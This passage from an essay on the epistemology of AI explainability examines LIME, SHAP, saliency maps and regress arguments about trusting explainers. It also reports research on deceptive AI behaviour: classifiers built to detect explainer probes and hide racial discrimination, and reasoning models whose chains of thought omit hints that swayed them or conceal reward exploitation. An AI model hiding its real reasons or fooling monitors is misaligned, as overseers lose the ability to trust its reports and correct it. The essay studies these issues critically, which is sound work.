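| Both symptoms | 1 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| One symptom | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | −0.64 |

A different black box, *f* = 0.8*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂, adds the symptoms up. LIME fits it perfectly at any setting and gives a contribution of 0.8 for each symptom. At *w* = 0.25, a doctor who sees only these contributions can't tell the two black boxes apart. But for a patient with only a headache, the first black box gives a score of 0 and the second gives 0.8.

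A careful analyst could notice the difference by calculating R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when the simple model reproduces every output. For the multiplying black box, R² is 2/(2 + *w*), or about 0.67 at *w* = 1 and 0.89 at *w* = 0.25, while for the adding one it is always 1. But she can bring R² as close to 1 as she likes by making *w* smaller, even though the black box still requires both symptoms, because a very small *w* practically removes the patient with neither symptom from the fit, and a linear model can fit the other three exactly.

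The contributions then approach 1 each, which is correct in the narrow sense that the score would fall by 1 if either symptom disappeared and the other remained. They do not show how the two symptoms work together. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make a related point about LIME in general. A straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere, so LIME's account of why a bank refused Steve a loan won't hold for Stacey. They conclude that LIME only rationalises individual decisions. That seems too harsh, because a statement about how the model behaves near Steve's case can be true and useful to Steve, even though it would be false as a statement of the bank's general rule.

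SHAP has a similar weakness, though it involves no choice of *w*. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a joint gain among the players. As Babic and colleagues explain with two friends sharing a taxi, the method adds the players in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. In the flu example, we can start from a patient with neither symptom. A headache adds nothing to the multiplying black box's score if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. But two quite different models produce the same value:

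| Rule for the flu score | Both symptoms | One symptom | Neither | Shapley value of each symptom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both symptoms required | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either symptom enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half a point for each | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

### Tests and theorems

The flu model is a toy, but researchers have found comparable failures in explainers applied to real networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, an early and influential study, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which are heatmaps meant to show which pixels mattered to an image classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change. They also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels and compared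 the heatmaps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

Some methods passed, including simple gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, did badly. Its heatmaps stayed much the same after the researchers randomised the network's higher layers, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the labels. People had found such heatmaps convincing because they showed the animal's outline, but that outline appears whether or not the network has learned anything about animals.

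Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of the test results depended on the tasks Adebayo and colleagues had chosen. If the object fills most of the picture, even a good heatmap may not change much. This weakens the conclusions about particular methods, but it also shows how hard it is to tell whether a heatmap matches a network, which premise 2 requires S to do.

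Explainers also disagree with one another. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explainers on four real data sets and found that they often differed about which features mattered most, or even whether a feature counted for or against the output. The data scientists they surveyed had no principled way to settle such conflicts and tended to use rules of thumb. Disagreement doesn't prove that any result was calculated incorrectly. For the flu model, LIME at *w* = 0.25 gives 0.8 and SHAP gives 0.5, and both figures are correct under their own formulas. But a doctor who wants to know how much the headache mattered has no reason to prefer either figure until she decides what she means by "mattered".

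Durán and Pozzi's worry about manipulation is realistic too. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race while LIME and SHAP attributed their outputs to harmless features. Both explainers query the model with artificial cases, which often look unlike any real person, so the researchers added a component that recognised such cases. The classifiers used race when a case looked real and an irrelevant feature when it looked artificial, so the explainers reported the irrelevant feature.

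The strongest general results are mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) studies explainers that give each feature a number and satisfy two conditions. An explainer is *complete* if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a baseline. It is *linear* if its explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each. SHAP meets both conditions. LIME generally isn't complete, because its numbers need not add up to the output. In the flu example at *w* = 0.25, LIME's model gave 0.96 where the black box gave 1.

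Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for moderately rich families of models, which include ordinary neural networks, an explainer that meets both conditions can do no better than random guessing at certain tasks, such as predicting whether a small increase in a feature will raise or lower the output. Roughly, this is because completeness ties the numbers to a comparison between the case and a baseline that may be far away, and a rich enough model's output can rise or fall near the case without affecting that comparison. A loan applicant who learns that her income contributed +0.3 to her score may conclude that earning a little more would raise it, but the score could drop instead.

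The theorem covers the worst case, and many real models behave more regularly. Bilodeau and colleagues also point out a simple remedy. Once the applicant has a specific question, someone can enter slightly higher incomes into the model and read off the scores, which may work better than a complicated explainer.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), by Eric Günther, Ulrike von Luxburg and colleagues, defines an informative explanation as one that narrows down the set of models that could have produced it, and uses learning theory to make this definition precise. It shows that many popular explainers are not informative about complex models unless the user can assume a good deal about the model beforehand. SHAP, for example, is not informative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree. Babic and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP are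 presented as explaining how a model made a decision, but at most supply reasons that would justify it.

This evidence strongly supports premise 2. Explainers fail to match models in ways that users would not notice, so S cannot take the match for granted. The evidence is much less favourable to premise 4. LIME and SHAP are well understood, which is why researchers could work out what they do, prove theorems about them and build classifiers that make them produce misleading explanations.

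### Models that need no explainer

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She says a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box in every case could replace it. If an explanation is wrong for one case in ten, users can't trust it for any particular case, because they don't know which cases it gets wrong. An explanation can leave something out without being wrong, as a good summary does. But the flu example supports her worry, since LIME's linear model gives the wrong score for every patient.

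Her best-known example, on the risk of reoffending, is a short list of rules that predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check the rules against his own record in seconds. There is no P, so premise 1 is false of anyone who uses such a list, and the regress never starts. The defendant can still object that the rules are unfair or that the predictions are wrong.

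The first of Durán and Jongsma's two replies is that no software is fully transparent, because programmers rely on what the computer scientists Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute call information hiding. A programmer who writes code to display a patient's blood results doesn't need to know how the machine stores a haemoglobin value or passes messages between processes, because the programming language hides these details. An interpretable model runs on top of the same hidden layers, so Durán and Jongsma would count it as partly opaque too.

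This reply proves too much. If hidden storage formats made a list of three rules opaque in a way that matters, they would also make a pocket calculator opaque, along with any program that reports the results of a reliability test. Humphreys's definition covers only the elements relevant to justifying the result, and Durán and Jongsma themselves call the storage format irrelevant to the design of the blood-test program. Such details can become relevant when something goes wrong, as Creel's cosmologists discovered. But someone can work through the three rules with a pencil and compare the answer with the computer's, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

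Their more serious reply is that restricting medicine to a handful of transparent algorithms would defeat much of the purpose of using AI there, which is to process very large amounts of data quickly and reliably. Babic and colleagues agree that interpretable models are admirable where developers can build them, but say that this is difficult for text and images. A simple model that performs as well as the complex one may be hard to find, and in some cases may not exist. They suggest that the chance of finding one depends on whether a few measurements can capture what matters in the data. A criminal record already consists of a few meaningful numbers, but a photograph of a mole consists of millions of pixels that mean nothing individually.

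Dermatologists do have a simple model for moles. The ABCD rule of dermoscopy, which Wilhelm Stolz and colleagues introduced in the 1990s, calculates a score like this:

score = 1.3 × asymmetry + 0.1 × border + 0.5 × colours + 0.5 × structures

A mole that is asymmetrical in both directions (2 points), has a sharp edge in four of eight segments (4 points), and contains four colours and three kinds of structure scores 2.6 + 0.4 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5. A score above 5.45 is highly suspicious. Anyone can follow the formula, but somebody has to look at the mole and decide whether it is asymmetrical and how many colours it contains. If a neural network makes those judgments, the doctor can see how the score follows from them but not how the network arrived at them.

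Rudin and her colleagues have tried to build interpretability into image networks themselves. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chaofan Chen, Rudin and others trained a network to classify birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. For a new bird's wing or beak, the network can display the training example it supposedly resembles. But the network measures resemblance with its own learned features. When Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) altered pictures in ways that people barely notice, the resemblance it measured changed considerably. So a user can see which parts the network matched without knowing which features made them match.

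Rudin's position therefore answers the regress where simple models work well, which is more common than deep learning enthusiasts often assume. For photographs of moles, developers probably still need a network that nobody can follow, so the question of whether P is opaque arises again.

### Which explainers are opaque

Premise 4 is true of some explainers but false of others, such as LIME. The calculation for the flu model used only school algebra, and a full-sized version differs mainly in having more features and more varied cases. In Creel's terms, a user can have functional transparency about LIME because she can know the rule that turns the model's answers into an explanation, though she has no such knowledge of the network it explains.

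A defender of premise 4 could object that LIME may create a thousand altered copies of a photograph and run each one through the black box. No one follows all that computation, so a run of LIME may well be opaque on Humphreys's strict definition. But LIME uses only the black box's outputs, which anyone can read. To follow what LIME did next, the user needs to know those outputs, but not how the black box produced them. She can't check a thousand lines of a regression by eye, but she can rerun it with different software. So even if LIME is strictly opaque, it is far less opaque than the network, which contradicts premise 4's claim that the two are equally opaque.

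The same is true of SHAP when a program calculates it exactly. With many features, there are too many orderings of the features to go through, so programs estimate the values from a sample. This adds error but doesn't make the method opaque. QII is also a clearly defined measure of how the output changes when the inputs change.

Premise 4 fitted guided backpropagation better, at least for some years. Its inventors published the rule in 2014, and anybody could run it, but researchers did not understand why its heatmaps looked as they did. Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel (2018) showed mathematically that the method partly reconstructs the input image, which explains why the outlines appear regardless of the label. Opacity in Humphreys's sense is relative to a time, and here mathematical analysis removed much of it without a further explainer.

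The premise fits best when the explainer is a large learned model. Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a neural network to write sentences explaining why a picture shows a particular kind of bird, for example by mentioning the colour of its beak. The explainer learned from people's descriptions of birds, so it could write a sensible sentence about the beak even if the classifier had used the background. A user who wants to know why the explainer mentioned the beak has the same difficulty as with the classifier.

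But even a learned explainer can be checked. FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a neural network trained to estimate Shapley values in one step, because calculating them properly takes too long. Its inner workings are as hard to follow as those of many classifiers. A user can still calculate the Shapley values for some cases by the slow method and see how close the network's estimates are. The sentences about birds can't be checked this way, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare them with.

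So the regress argument, as it stands, fails against LIME and SHAP, the explainers that Durán discusses most. But this doesn't show that people are justified in relying on them. LIME gave the same contributions for two different black boxes even though every step of its calculation was visible, so the doctor could not tell whether P matched A by seeing how P works. She could have found out by comparing P's and A's scores for a patient with only a headache. Premise 3 rules out such evidence, since it says that only P's transparency could justify her belief in the match.

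## Whether the demand for justification must repeat, and whether that is harmful

Durán and Jongsma do not explain why only transparency could justify S in relying on P. A doctor who doubts her blood-pressure monitor compares its readings with another monitor's and is unlikely to open the case. If S may check an explainer in the same way, premise 3 is false and the series can stop at P. Otherwise, premise 5 still requires showing that a series of explainers would leave S with no justification at all.

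### Being justified and being able to show it

In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, the philosopher William Alston distinguishes being justified in believing something from being justified in believing that one is justified, which are easy to confuse. He uses food to make a similar point against sceptics about knowledge. Cardboard isn't nourishing, but a person who can't rule out that her dinner is cardboard may still be eating a nourishing dinner, because that depends on what the food is, not on what she knows about it.

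Alston applies the distinction to a regress adapted from Sextus Empiricus, an ancient Greek sceptic. A belief is justified only if it satisfies some valid principle of justification. The sceptic infers that the believer must also be justified in thinking that there is such a principle and that it covers her case. That requires another principle, and so on. Alston replies that the regress "never gets started" because the belief only has to satisfy the principle. The believer needs a justification for the principle only if she also believes that her original belief is justified.

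Suppose a heatmap correctly shows a doctor that the classifier responded to a mole's border, and the explainer that produced the heatmap is nearly always right about such things. If reliability can justify beliefs, a possibility Alston wants to leave open, then her belief about the border may be justified even though she has never asked how the explainer works. Seeing how it works might help her show that her belief was justified, but premise 3 requires her to see this for the belief to be justified at all.

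The distinction doesn't help everyone who uses an explainer, though. Alston accepts that someone who bases one belief on another must be justified in holding the second. He rejects the condition that she must also be justified in thinking that the second supports the first. His example is a man who gets the local news from his newspaper and assumes, correctly but without thinking about it, that the paper is reliable. Alston doubts that this lack of reflection stops the man from learning what has happened in his town.

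A doctor who takes a heatmap at face value is like the newspaper reader. But a doctor who reasons "this explainer is accurate, so the classifier used the border" uses the explainer's accuracy as a premise, and by Alston's own condition she needs a justification for it. S is in the second doctor's position, because S claims that P reveals what goes on inside A. Premise 2 therefore still holds for S, though the kind of evidence that would satisfy it remains open.

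*Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism* objects that rationalists who escape the sceptic in this way end up relying on faith. That seems too harsh on the doctor, but it has some force against a hospital deciding whether to buy an explainer. The hospital wants to know whether its doctors would be justified in relying on the product. Telling it that they would be if the product happened to be accurate doesn't help, because the hospital needs evidence that the product is accurate.

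### Trusting an explainer for its record

Durán and Jongsma can't easily insist that this evidence must come from the explainer's workings. They accept a reliable classifier's output even if nobody can understand how the classifier works, and an explainer is also a program with outputs. If reliability can justify belief in an opaque program's output, it can justify belief in a heatmap from an opaque explainer, and premise 3 is false. If it can't, premise 3 may survive, but reliability also can't justify the doctor's belief in the opaque classifier's label, and Durán and Jongsma lose their own account of trust.

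Their best reply is that a defender of transparency who takes the first option, trusting P because of its test results, has conceded their point that reliability justifies trust. She might as well have tested A and done without the explainer.

This reply works against anyone who accepts Durán's Definition 1, since whoever applies it to A has no obvious reason not to apply it to P. It doesn't work against someone who holds only that transparency contributes to justified trust. Investors trust an auditor because of her record, though few of them could follow her methods. They may still learn from her report that last year's profit came from selling a building, which they could not have learned from the company's record of profits. Similarly, a doctor can learn from A's record only how often labels like this one are right, but P's record can justify her in believing that the classifier responded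 to a hair lying across the mole, and that belief gives her a reason to doubt the label.

A better objection to trusting P for its record is that explainers are harder to test than classifiers. A hospital can count a classifier's mistakes because biopsies show which moles were melanoma, but it has no comparable test for what a network computed. As Peters suggested, testers can mask the features that the explainer highlights, for instance by blurring the mole's border in a copy of the photograph. But if the melanoma score then falls, that might be only because the network wasn't trained on photographs of blurred moles.

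Sara Hooker and colleagues found a way round this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They removed the pixels that an explainer ranked as most important from the training and test images, then trained a new network on the altered images. If the explainer had picked out the informative pixels, the new network should have done much worse than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels removed. Several popular explainers did no better than the random choice. The test has a weakness, because the new network may learn to use features that the old one ignored. But it can still give an explainer a bad result while treating it as a black box, and Premise 3 rules out evidence of this kind.

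Nick Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends explainers in general on the grounds that testing can justify them. The defence covers models that researchers use for scientific discovery, but not generative models. Like Peters, Oh appeals to human experts who can't accurately explain their own judgments. Oh cites studies by Merim Bilalić and colleagues in which chess players who had spotted a familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, while their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered to the first. We accept such experts because of their results, and Oh argues that we can accept explainers on similar terms.

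Oh proposes two principles. *Mediated understanding* means that scientists learn from a model by combining its behaviour with an explainer, their own knowledge of the field, and experiments. For example, an explainer might suggest that a model predicts a disease from a certain protein. Researchers then test whether the protein is involved in the disease and use the result to decide what to examine in the model next. *Bounded factivity* means that an explanation can be true within stated limits and still be useful, like a physicist's frictionless plane. Oh sets aside explainers that do no better than random attribution, citing Hooker and colleagues among others.

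Oh's defence is convincing for explainers as a source of hypotheses. If the experiment confirms that the protein causes the disease, the scientists have learned something whether or not the model used the protein. The experiment therefore doesn't show that P matches A. A pathologist could confirm that ragged borders are a sign of melanoma even if the classifier had responded to the hair. To learn why the classifier labelled this mole as it did, the doctor needs tests of the explainer against the classifier. Oh assumes that his explainers have "imperfect but non-trivial fidelity" to the model, but S lacks evidence of that fidelity. His argument can't help S until someone runs tests like Hooker's.

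### Where a chain of reasons can end

Tests also need justification, so S can ask why the random comparison was fair, and then ask for a reason to believe the answer. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg 2017) traces this problem to Agrippa, a Greek philosopher of about the first century AD whose arguments Sextus passed on. Someone who keeps having to give reasons for her reasons must continue without end, return to a reason she has already given, or stop at one for which she gives no reason. Agrippa's followers thought that none of these produced a justification, and they concluded that people should suspend judgment.

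Infinitists accept the endless series. Peter Klein, the view's main defender, argues that a good chain of reasons must not repeat or stop arbitrarily, so it must go on forever. Critics object that people have finite minds. Klein answers that a reason only has to be available to a person, much as the sum 366 + 71 = 437 is available to someone who has never worked it out but could. How many reasons she must produce depends on the context. Klein's answer is little help to a person who has only explainers to appeal to, since nobody has built an endless supply of them. Infinitism could help S only if some of the further reasons were of another kind, such as test results, but premise 3 excludes those.

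Coherentists hold that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by how well it fits into the system. Atkinson and Peijnenburg point out that this is subtler than accepting the circle, which is how the position is often described. A doctor, for example, might find that a heatmap agrees with a second explainer, with the effect of blurring the border, and with what dermatologists know about melanoma. The standard objection, from Bertrand Russell, is that one could invent a perfectly coherent story in which William Stubbs, a Victorian bishop who died in his bed, was hanged for murder. Two explainers could likewise agree and both be wrong about the network. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) discusses a related difficulty, that people often have to rely on a source of belief when they argue that it is reliable. He was mostly optimistic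 that they could still be justified.

Foundationalists accept that a chain of justification can stop, because they hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs and that the rest depend on these. Aristotle thought this obvious, and most later philosophers agreed until the twentieth century. A foundationalist could let S's chain end when somebody sees on a screen that the score fell from 0.9 to 0.3 after the border was blurred. Agrippa's followers would call that stopping point arbitrary, but S can at least give a reason for stopping there, since anyone who repeats the test can see the same number.

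Each of these views implies that a believer can sometimes be justified despite the demand for further reasons. To keep premise 5, Durán and Jongsma would have to reject all of them, and their argument would then apply to far more than transparency. It would apply equally to a doctor's belief in the trial results for her classifier, since she can be asked for reasons for that belief too. But they think doctors can have justified beliefs about the outputs of medical AI, so they must accept that some chains of reasons end in a way that justifies belief. They can still say that a chain made up entirely of explainers doesn't, but whether that is true depends on what supports each explainer apart from the next one.

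### Instruments that check instruments

Scientists have faced this difficulty whenever they used a new instrument to look for something no other instrument could detect. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built their own bars and found nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins described the dispute in *Changing Order* (1985). To know whether a detector worked, the physicists had to know whether it gave the right result. The right result depended on whether there were waves strong enough to detect, and to find that out they needed a working detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He argued that evidence and logic alone could not break the circle, and that the physicists reached agreement partly through persuasion and reputation.

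Collins noted that lasers present no such problem, because the builder of a powerful laser knows that it works when it vaporises concrete. A mole classifier is like the laser, since biopsies show whether it works. An explainer is more like Weber's bars, because checking whether it is right about the network seems to require already knowing what the network responds to.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). Weber's critics had calibrated their bars by sending in pulses of known energy and checking that the bars registered them. Weber's preferred way of analysing the data was worse at finding these pulses than the critics' way. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape from the pulses, so the critics also analysed their own data by his method and still found no waves. They also found mistakes in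 his work. He had reported that his detector and one in another laboratory had responded at the same moments, but the clock times on the two sets of records were about four hours apart.

Collins was right that calibration rests on an assumption, since a pulse is only a stand-in for the unknown signal. But the physicists could partly test that assumption too. By the end, Weber's defenders had to suppose that his bars picked up a kind of wave that similar bars missed and that neither method of analysis revealed in anyone else's data. Franklin seems to me to have the better argument, because such reasons can make a claim very implausible without proving it false.

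Researchers can calibrate explainers in a similar way, by giving them networks whose workings are partly known in advance. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), by Yilun Zhou and colleagues, tested several methods like this. The researchers weakened the link between the data's original contents and its labels, then added an artificial feature that predicted the labels, such as a watermark on a photograph. A network that still labelled the altered examples accurately had to be using the added feature, so a good explainer should have pointed to it. The methods they tested had several deficiencies. Weber's objection applies here too, since an explainer that finds a watermark may still miss whatever a network uses in photographs of moles. But if an explainer misses the watermark, researchers can tell that it has failed without looking inside it.

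Agreement between instruments can also count as evidence. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed dense bodies, small dark spots that biologists saw in blood platelets under an electron microscope. The spots might have been artefacts produced by the microscope. The biologists placed the platelets on a tiny grid with labelled squares, so that they could find the same platelet again, and looked at it under a fluorescence microscope. The spots appeared in the same places. An electron microscope passes electrons through the specimen, while a fluorescence microscope collects light that the specimen gives off, so they share little physics. Hacking argued that it would be an absurd coincidence if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern. This agreement could convince a biologist who had no complete theory of either microscope.

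The argument depends on the instruments failing in different ways. Suppose each of two explainers wrongly highlights the border in one in five of the networks that ignore it. If their mistakes are independent, both will make this mistake for only one network in 25. If the mistakes have a common cause, both may make it for one in five, and the second explainer adds no evidence. LIME and SHAP are closer to the second case, since the same technique made both give misleading explanations of Slack's classifiers. Agreement between LIME and an experiment in which researchers switched off units inside the network would be stronger evidence.

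The instruments must also measure the same thing. Both microscopes showed the spots, but LIME and SHAP measured different things about the headache. A fair comparison would test them on a question with a single right answer, such as whether the model would still predict flu without the headache.

### What happens to probability along the chain

Calibration and independent agreement give an explainer some support that doesn't come from a further explainer. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show mathematically why this matters by studying chains in which each reason makes the one before it more probable without guaranteeing it. They treat raising probability in this way as necessary but not sufficient for justification.

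Imagine a series of explainers, each of which reports that the one before it is working correctly. Let *p*₀ be the probability that P is correct about the classifier, *p*₁ the probability that the explainer vouching for P is correct, and so on. Suppose that each layer is correct with probability α if the next layer is correct, and with probability β if the next layer is wrong. Then:

*p*₀ = α*p*₁ + β(1 − *p*₁) = β + (α − β)*p*₁

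The same equation connects *p*₁ with *p*₂, and *p*₂ with *p*₃. Substituting each into the one before, for *n* layers beyond P, gives:

*p*₀ = β[1 + (α − β) + (α − β)² + … + (α − β)ⁿ⁻¹] + (α − β)ⁿ*p*ₙ

If α − β is less than 1, its powers shrink towards zero, so the last layer matters less as the chain grows. The rest of the sum approaches β/(1 − α + β).

If α = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the chain settles at 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. These values of α and β are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real series of explainers. With ten layers, the last one can change the result by at most 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06. If β is 0, the sum in brackets is zero, which leaves a factor of 0.95 for each layer.

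| Layers beyond P | β = 0.2, last layer correct | β = 0.2, last layer wrong | β = 0, last layer correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The philosopher C. I. Lewis believed that every endless chain of probabilities behaves like the last column. He argued that probable beliefs must rest on something certain, because otherwise one would keep multiplying fractions until the probability reached zero. Russell used the same argument in 1948. Both had left out the β term, the chance that a belief is true even though the reason given for it is false. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, pointed this out to Russell, who admitted the mistake. Lewis doubted that the correction mattered and challenged Reichenbach to prove that such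 a chain could converge to a value other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without answering, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply the proof.

For explainers, β measures how likely an explainer is to be right when the next explainer, which is used to check it, is wrong. It would be odd for β to be exactly zero, since a faulty tester doesn't break the thermometers it tests. But S can't assume any particular value without evidence about the explainer itself, such as a good result on networks with watermarks. Premise 3 rules out such evidence, because it accepts only the transparency of P, which S can establish only through the next explainer. In effect, premise 3 makes S reason as if β were 0. On that assumption, premise 5 is correct and a long series of explainers leaves S with almost no justification, but this harm doesn't follow without premise 3.

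Atkinson and Peijnenburg also discuss a similar distinction that medieval philosophers drew between series of causes. When a hand moves a stick and the stick moves a stone, the stick gets all its power to move the stone from the hand, so the series needs a first mover. Abraham was the father of Isaac, and Isaac of Jacob, but Isaac did not need Abraham's help to father Jacob. Thomas Aquinas and others thought that a series of fathers, unlike a series of sticks, could do without a first member. A series of explainers resembles the series of sticks if each explainer's only credentials come from the next one.

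A chain can settle on a probability that is too low. If α stays at 0.95 and β at 0.05, the limit is 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss. Other chains never settle on a probability. If each layer guaranteed the one before it, and nothing else supported any of them, then α would be 1 and β would be 0. Every layer would have the same probability, however long the chain, and S could not tell what it was.

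One can object that α and β themselves need support. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept this and say that such probabilities come from observation and experiment. For example, when bacteria inherit a trait, researchers can count how often daughters have it when their mothers do and when their mothers don't. Atkinson and Peijnenburg add that anyone who questions the figures can examine them in the same way. A foundationalist may reply that the experiments have become the new foundation. That may well be right, but it doesn't support premise 3, because an experiment that measures how often an explainer is right is a test of its reliability.

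A hospital might use one explainer to check another, but nobody stacks ten. With one checker, the top row of the table applies, so P is correct with probability 0.95 if the checker is correct and 0.20 if it is wrong. P's reliability therefore depends heavily on the checker. Adding more layers would reduce this dependence, but testing P directly is much easier. If such tests raised β from 0.20 to 0.90, a faulty checker would lower the probability that P is correct by only 0.05.

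## Explaining language models: stated reasoning and internal mechanisms

LIME, SHAP and heatmaps suit models that return a label or a score. Language models return text, and people who want to know how one reached an answer mostly use other methods. They can read the reasoning the model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, or use mechanistic interpretability to look inside the network. Both methods seem to have an advantage over the explainers Durán and Jongsma had in mind. A chain of thought comes from A itself, so there is no separate P to doubt, and with mechanistic interpretability, researchers can examine A's internal numbers instead of guessing from its outputs.

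### Reasoning that the model writes itself

Suppose a doctor gives a language model a referral letter about a mole and asks how soon a dermatologist should see the patient. The model writes three paragraphs about the mole's size, its growth and the family history, then recommends a routine appointment. Developers train "reasoning models" to write such passages, often very long ones, before answering.

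The doctor can follow every sentence of the written reasoning, whereas nobody can follow the network's arithmetic. But the reasoning is also output from the same network that produced the recommendation, and it can leave out whatever decided that recommendation. For example, it might not mention that the letter ended with "probably nothing to worry about", even if the model would have recommended an urgent appointment without those words. Premise 2 therefore applies here too, since the doctor needs a reason to believe that the written reasoning matches what the model computed.

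Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that this worry is realistic. As *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises their result, a chain of thought can rationalise an answer that really came from a superficial cue in the prompt. Researchers have since turned the idea into a standard test with four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
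2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The test doesn't require access to the network's internals. Because the experimenters added the hint, they have good evidence that it caused the change when the model switches its answer to the hinted option. They can then compare this with the model's written reasoning.

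The best-known version is a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, whose main results are reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that included it, so a long chain of thought is not evidence that the hint has been disclosed. When models had learned during training to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned exploiting them less than 2% of the time.

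Young then ran the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind, for example, was the opinion of a Stanford professor, and another was a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. The hints changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. By Young's main measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size.

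DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and his judge used a looser standard for acknowledgment. If so, both figures depend on the test and the version of the model.

The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on the choice of judge. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which he asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second method searched the text for telltale phrases, counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The table gives the percentage of cases that each method counted as acknowledging the hint. It omits the sixth kind of hint, which reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

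| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Answer expected by the automatic grader | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor's opinion comes second from bottom in one column and top in the other, probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor only to set the opinion aside. A phrase search would count that mention, but a judge looking for dependence on the opinion would not. This is a small case of the transparency regress, since one language model that nobody can follow is checking another. A person can easily stop it by reading a few hundred of the passages and counting the judge's mistakes. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human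 readers.

The test has other limits. Some answers would have changed to the hinted option even without the hint, so the model was right not to mention it. A chain of thought that acknowledges the hint may still misdescribe everything else that affected the answer. The percentages also cover only planted hints, which are usually easy to name. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for mismatches without planting anything, for instance by checking whether models argue for the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers. Reasoning models did better than other models but still produced such arguments.

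Many users see less than Young's judge did because they read only the final answer. Using a keyword count, Young found that the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time on average, and the final answer 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A doctor whose software displays only the final answer and a short justification would usually not learn about a hint that swayed the model.

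If the chain of thought reads "the GP thinks this is harmless, so routine", the doctor has a strong reason to discount the recommendation. She learns much less from one that contains nothing suspicious, because Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers followed a hint, its reasoning left the hint out three times out of four. Chains of thought are therefore more useful as reasons to doubt an output than as reasons to believe it. Young cites Bowen Baker and colleagues for a similar view, that people can usefully monitor a model through reasoning that doesn't mirror its computation perfectly. Such monitoring may be getting harder. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its tests showed a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought.

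*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also reports an objection from Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, who argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. They are right. Because the tests only compare outputs, they can be run without an explainer, but they can't show what the network did with a hint that mattered.

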